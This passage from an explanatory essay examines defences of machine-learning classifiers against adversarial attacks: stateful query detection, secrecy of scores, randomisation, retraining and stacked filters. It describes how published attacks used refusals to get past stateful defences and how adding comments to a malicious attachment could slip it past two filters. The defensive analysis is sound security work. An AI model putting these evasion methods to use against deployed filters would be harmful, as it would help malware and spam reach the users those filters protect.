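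In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) beat Blacklight and three similar systems by using refusals to adjust their attacks. One of these attacks estimates a gradient by adding random patterns to copies of an image. Stronger patterns make the copies less alike, so the system refuses fewer of them, but they also make the estimate rougher. The improved attack first tries several strengths to find the weakest one that mostly gets through. If the system still refuses a copy, the attack tries again with another pattern. Similar changes to six known attacks raised the best success rates from almost 0% to almost 100%, within a practical number of queries. Success rates stayed high when Feng and colleagues adjusted the defences in several ways.

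A stricter similarity rule would refuse more legitimate queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are nearly identical for harmless reasons. It proposes also checking the scores, because an attack near the decision boundary produces a long run of queries on which the top two labels are almost tied. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) examines whole sequences of queries instead of comparing them one by one. Such methods may make query attacks slower and more expensive again. They could also catch Papernot and colleagues' method of copying a model, which sends altered versions of earlier queries, as *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) points out. But an adversarial example computed on a stand-in model may reach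 the filter as a single query, with no earlier version in the history to match.

### What secrecy buys

Hiding whether a model is hardened made a difference of at most about one percentage point in Fenaux and colleagues' calculations. Hiding the model's scores has a larger effect. At 1,000 queries a day, the median attack in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments would take 12 days if the attacker saw all the scores and more than seven years if the attacker saw only the label.

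This advantage has shrunk as attacks improved. The most efficient label-only attack in Debenedetti and colleagues' tests needed only a few hundred queries, although its task was easier because any wrong label counted as success. Secrets also tend to leak, as they did through Cylance's log and Proofpoint's email headers. A company can't replace a leaked model as easily as a password, because a new model trained on the same data would have many of the same weaknesses.

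*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* accepts that a defender may keep some things secret, including the model's parameters and the random choices it makes as it runs, but argues that a convincing test should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method and send queries. It also rejects defences that only make attacks take longer to compute, because a model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

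### Random choices

Random choices are the one secret that an operator can renew with every input, but an attacker may not need to know them. The resizing and padding defence in the table takes an image 299 pixels wide, resizes it to a random width from 299 to 330, and places it at random in a frame of 331 by 331. That gives 12,528 possible arrangements. Averaging the gradient over a sample of them produced images that the classifier got wrong ten times out of ten. The defence's designers had thought an attack that allowed for so many arrangements would be computationally impossible.

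Diffusion-based cleaning benefits more from randomness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a test in which the robust accuracy of DiffPure-style cleaning fell from an estimated 46.84% to 16.8% once the randomness was controlled. If these figures are comparable, about 30 percentage points of the apparent robustness depend on the attacker being unable to predict the random choices. An operator who generates those choices properly can rely on them staying unpredictable for as long as the system runs.

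Randomness can also help an attacker who is allowed to resubmit files. If a filter's random choices give a blocked file a 30% chance of passing on each attempt, sending it three times gives a 66% chance that it passes at least once. A filter without randomness would block it every time. An operator can prevent this by keeping a record of blocked files, or by taking a vote over many random runs, as randomised smoothing does, though voting makes the answer more predictable.

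### How long an update lasts

Retraining works best against a trick the operator already knows, such as the added words in Lowd and Meek's tests or the drawn stubble in Sarridis and colleagues' tests. Once that trick stops working, the attacker will look for another, and how long the update helps depends on how quickly they find one.

The operator also has to notice an attack before responding to it. If a disguised file gets through, the filter's records label it harmless, like any other file that passed. Unless a user reports it or another check finds it, the next training set may include it with that label, and retraining will make the disguise more effective. Proofpoint's five-minute updates can block a known disguise quickly, but they don't shorten the time it takes to discover a new one.

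Retraining from a new random starting point, without new examples, would remove many weaknesses peculiar to one network but leave many that come from the data. In Nakkiran's experiments, about half the standard adversarial examples computed on one model also fooled a newly trained one, but almost none of those he had designed not to transfer did. Most operators also keep their old data and add to it, so the patterns that made last year's filter easy to fool are still in the training set and may still predict the label well.

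A company may retrain its own last layer every night but leave the public pretrained layers beneath it unchanged for years. Abdelkader and colleagues' attack needed only those public layers, so nightly retraining would not make the attacker's copy out of date. Replacing the public network would help more, but the new one may have been trained on much the same images.

Updates are most useful when combined with query limits. If an attack needs 300 queries and the operator allows 50 a day, the attack takes six days. A filter that changes every two days will have changed twice before the attack finishes, and some of what the attacker learned will no longer hold. The query limit does not delay an attacker who works on a stand-in.

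### Putting one check behind another

Suppose two filters each let through 20% of attacks. If their errors are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of attacks get past both. But if the second filter lets through 70% of the attacks that fooled the first, 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% get past both. In that case, the second filter stops only 30% of the attacks that reach it, even though it stops 80% when tested alone.

Shared training data produces this overlap. For example, the attachment filter described earlier, which subtracts 0.3 for each comment, might have a second filter behind it. The second filter learned from the same files, so it also treats comments as a sign of a harmless file, but it subtracts only 0.2 for each. Both filters block anything that scores above 3. The malicious file scores 3.5 on the first and 3.6 on the second, so both block it. With three added comments, it scores 2.6 and 3.0 and passes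 both, even if the attacker didn't know about the second filter. Two products built on the same pretrained network can overlap in the same way, even if their owners have never shared a file.

An attacker who does know about both filters can search for an input that passes both. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested this on several combined defences, including a group of detectors and a method that compares the classifier's answers before and after simplifying the image. Small changes still fooled the combinations, which were not much stronger than their parts. Adversarial examples designed for one of these defences often worked on others too. The 4% in the first calculation therefore assumes both that the filters' mistakes are unrelated and that the attacker isn't targeting both filters at once. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) extends the concern to companies that use closely related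 AI models to write, protect and test their software, since a trick that fools one model may also fool the others.

A check that doesn't learn from examples can be more independent, but only if the attacker's change doesn't affect it. Running an attachment in a sealed test environment is a good second check, because added comments don't alter what its scripts do. Some malware stays inactive when it detects such an environment, but the attacker then needs a different technique from adding comments. Blocking all attachments that contain scripts is even stronger if the attack needs scripts, though it also blocks harmless files that contain them. For spam, checks on the account and its activity, like those in Facebook's first layers, don't depend on the wording. For an age check, drawing a moustache on a child's face doesn't affect a check of an identity document.

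Other fixed rules give little extra protection. An antivirus program may compare each file with a list of exact fingerprints of known malware. Changing one byte changes the fingerprint, so an edit that fools the classifier also defeats this check.

Independent checks also produce more false alarms. If two filters each wrongly block 0.1% of 10 million legitimate items a day, and never the same ones, users lose 20,000 items a day instead of the 10,000 they would lose with one filter. A second filter that made the same mistakes as the first would add no false alarms, but it would add no security either. Before adding a second filter, an operator can measure the added security by running it on attacks that got past the first, and the added false alarms by running it on legitimate items that the first let through.
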